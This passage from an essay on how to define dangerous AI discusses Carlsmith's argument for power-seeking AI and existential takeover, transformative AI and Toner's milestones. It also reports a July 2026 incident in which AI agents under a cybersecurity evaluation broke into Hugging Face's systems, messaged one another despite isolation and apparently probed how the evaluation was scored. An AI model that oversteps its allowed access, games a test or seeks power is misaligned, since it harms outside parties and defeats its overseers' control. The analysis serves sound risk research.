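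One reader answered the entry for a fast take-off by pointing out that separate abilities can reinforce one another. Suppose a machine can design chips and write training software, and each year each ability rises by a tenth of the other. If both start at 100, they reach 110 after one year, 121 after two and about 259 after ten. The reader is right that growth can be exponential without any single quantity of intelligence. Fods12 replied that there could be dozens of abilities and that they might also hold one another back. Even if they don't, better software might not help with chip design, in which case chip design stays at 100 and software improves by only ten points a year. A forecast of a fast take-off therefore still requires evidence about how strongly the abilities help one another.

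Other readers questioned the entries on goals, pointing out that high-functioning sociopaths can be good at nearly everything people do and still care little about others, and that some celebrated intellectuals have had terrible moral views. Fods12 answered that a capable machine might well end up with goals opposed to human values, but would grow dissatisfied with one as narrow as making paperclips. Fods12 thereby concedes most of what the argument for danger requires. People might be no better off if a machine took over the world's energy supply to study the universe than if it did so to make paperclips.

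### Advanced, planning and strategically aware

Another way to avoid equivocation is to name the abilities that would make a machine dangerous instead of calling them intelligence. Carlsmith does this in the main argument of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In the background to that argument, he does say that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire", but he invites anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. He compares it to the quality of a house, which also has many dimensions, and notes that a mansion can still be better than a shack.

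His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** They use a model of the world to make plans for reaching their objectives, and carry the plans out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their models represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people.

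AlphaGo makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only a Go board. Writing a business plan on request doesn't show that a language model is an agentic planner, since the model may not be using the plan to pursue anything.

Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so, but that it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the systems in use will then seek power, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage, and that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent in 2021, and above 10 per cent a year later. His original estimate gave a 65 per cent chance that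 people will be able to build the systems by 2070, which implies roughly an 8 per cent chance that the rest would follow if they can.

This version avoids Müller and Cannon's charge, because every step is about the same kind of system. Carlsmith also relies on a claim about how hard it is to build systems with safe goals, rather than on the claim that any goal is possible. Engineering evidence can support or undermine his claim. If Müller and Cannon are right that such systems would reflect on their goals and improve them, the third step becomes less likely, but the argument remains valid.

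Some of the vagueness moves to the phrase "some set of tasks", which could mean hacking alone or nearly everything a government does. The tasks that bring power also change, since being the world's best hacker matters less if everyone has excellent defences. Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise and includes systems that might not be threatening, even together. He knows of no threshold of capability that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and doubts that there is one. He also thinks muddled ideas about planning and objectives are one of the most likely reasons his argument could mislead. And he has to show that people would build systems that plan, since tasks such as translation may not require planning.

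His conclusion is about systems weaker than superintelligence. They needn't surpass people in virtually all domains, and many of them together could do what no single one could. But the weaker they are, the harder it is to argue that people couldn't stop them, so the fifth step may require much more capable systems than the first does.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument into smaller claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of these will seek power. Researchers can look for evidence of each claim separately. However, because each claim is only about "some" systems, one confirmed case in a laboratory would make it true without showing that the behaviour is common or hard to stop.

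### Transformative AI

"Transformative AI" describes AI by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, in a definition Carlsmith quotes, uses the term for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Applying this definition doesn't require measuring intelligence, and it covers many narrow programs as well as one general machine.

Carlsmith doesn't use "transformative AI" for his threshold because AI that took power from everyone would already be transformative. He calls that transformation "the result, not the cause". Defining a dangerous machine by its effects is correct, but it doesn't help anyone identify one beforehand. It is also unclear how large or sudden a change has to be to compare with the industrial revolution, and historians may need decades to decide what caused it.

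A forecast of transformative AI isn't necessarily a forecast of superintelligence or catastrophe, since the transformation could be mostly good. But the differences between these terms can get lost. As background to his 65 per cent estimate, Carlsmith lists forecasts for transformative AI, AGI, parity between people and machines, and the automation of every task. None of these forecasts is about systems with his three properties, though he treats them only as rough evidence.

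### Naming the milestone

When Toner asks forecasters to name the milestone they mean, she also wants them to say why it would cause a sudden change. She gives four examples:

| Milestone | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| AI does all AI research and development | An intelligence explosion |
| AI is as adaptable as people | Massive and irreversible job losses |
| AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could do without people |
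| AI is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | A radical change in how people should treat it |

Specific terms let people dispute one link in the argument at a time. Someone might accept that AI will do all AI research and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post responding to Toner, says specific terms also have the advantage of making it easier to show that a forecaster was wrong.

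Some of the milestones are much clearer than others. Self-sufficiency depends on mines, power stations and factories, so people could largely check whether AI had achieved it. "As adaptable as people" again leaves open which people, which tasks and how much training. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and a conscious machine might pose no threat.

The LessWrong post also discusses "takeover-capable" AI. That term is closer to what people fear than "AGI" is, but it has the same problem as "transformative AI", because it describes an outcome and not the abilities that would produce it. "Capable" is also ambiguous. One reader of the post asks when humans became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but one could say the Stone Age, since people's brains were already good enough, or never, since no one person could do it alone in a room with a notepad. A machine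 might likewise be capable of a takeover with a million copies and a cooperative government, but not by itself.

None of Toner's milestones requires superintelligence by definition, though according to the LessWrong post, superintelligence may already be close in fields where machines can check their own answers.

### An incident in 2026

If the danger depends on particular abilities, a system might be dangerous without meeting any definition of AGI. This is clearly true of ordinary damage, since computer viruses do a lot of harm without being intelligent. It is harder to establish for systems that make their own plans.

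In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 700 agents took part and had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed to METR to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Some definitions of AGI already covered the best language models, so the incident doesn't show that a system can be dangerous without meeting *any* of them. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, agrees with Chen and colleagues that general intelligence had arrived by the start of the year. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd notes that current systems also count as "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale, though they are still worse than almost everyone at managing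 work that takes more than a couple of days. So the agents probably met the most generous definitions but not the demanding ones. Hugging Face's systems were equally compromised whichever definition is used, and anyone trying to prevent another break-in would learn more from asking what the agents could do and what they had access to than from asking whether they were AGI.

The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a break-in at one company falls far short of the trillion dollars of damage that Carlsmith describes, and even further short of humanity permanently losing power.

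The incident does bear on Müller and Cannon's doubt about machines that look beyond the board. The agents went outside the test OpenAI had set them, and what they did there still seems to have been for the sake of the test. They evidently didn't need to surpass people in virtually all domains to do this, and doing it didn't lead them to decide that breaking into another company was wrong. Müller and Cannon can answer that a far more intelligent machine would have reflected further. That is possible, but people would have to rely on the machine reaching the right conclusion before it did serious harm.
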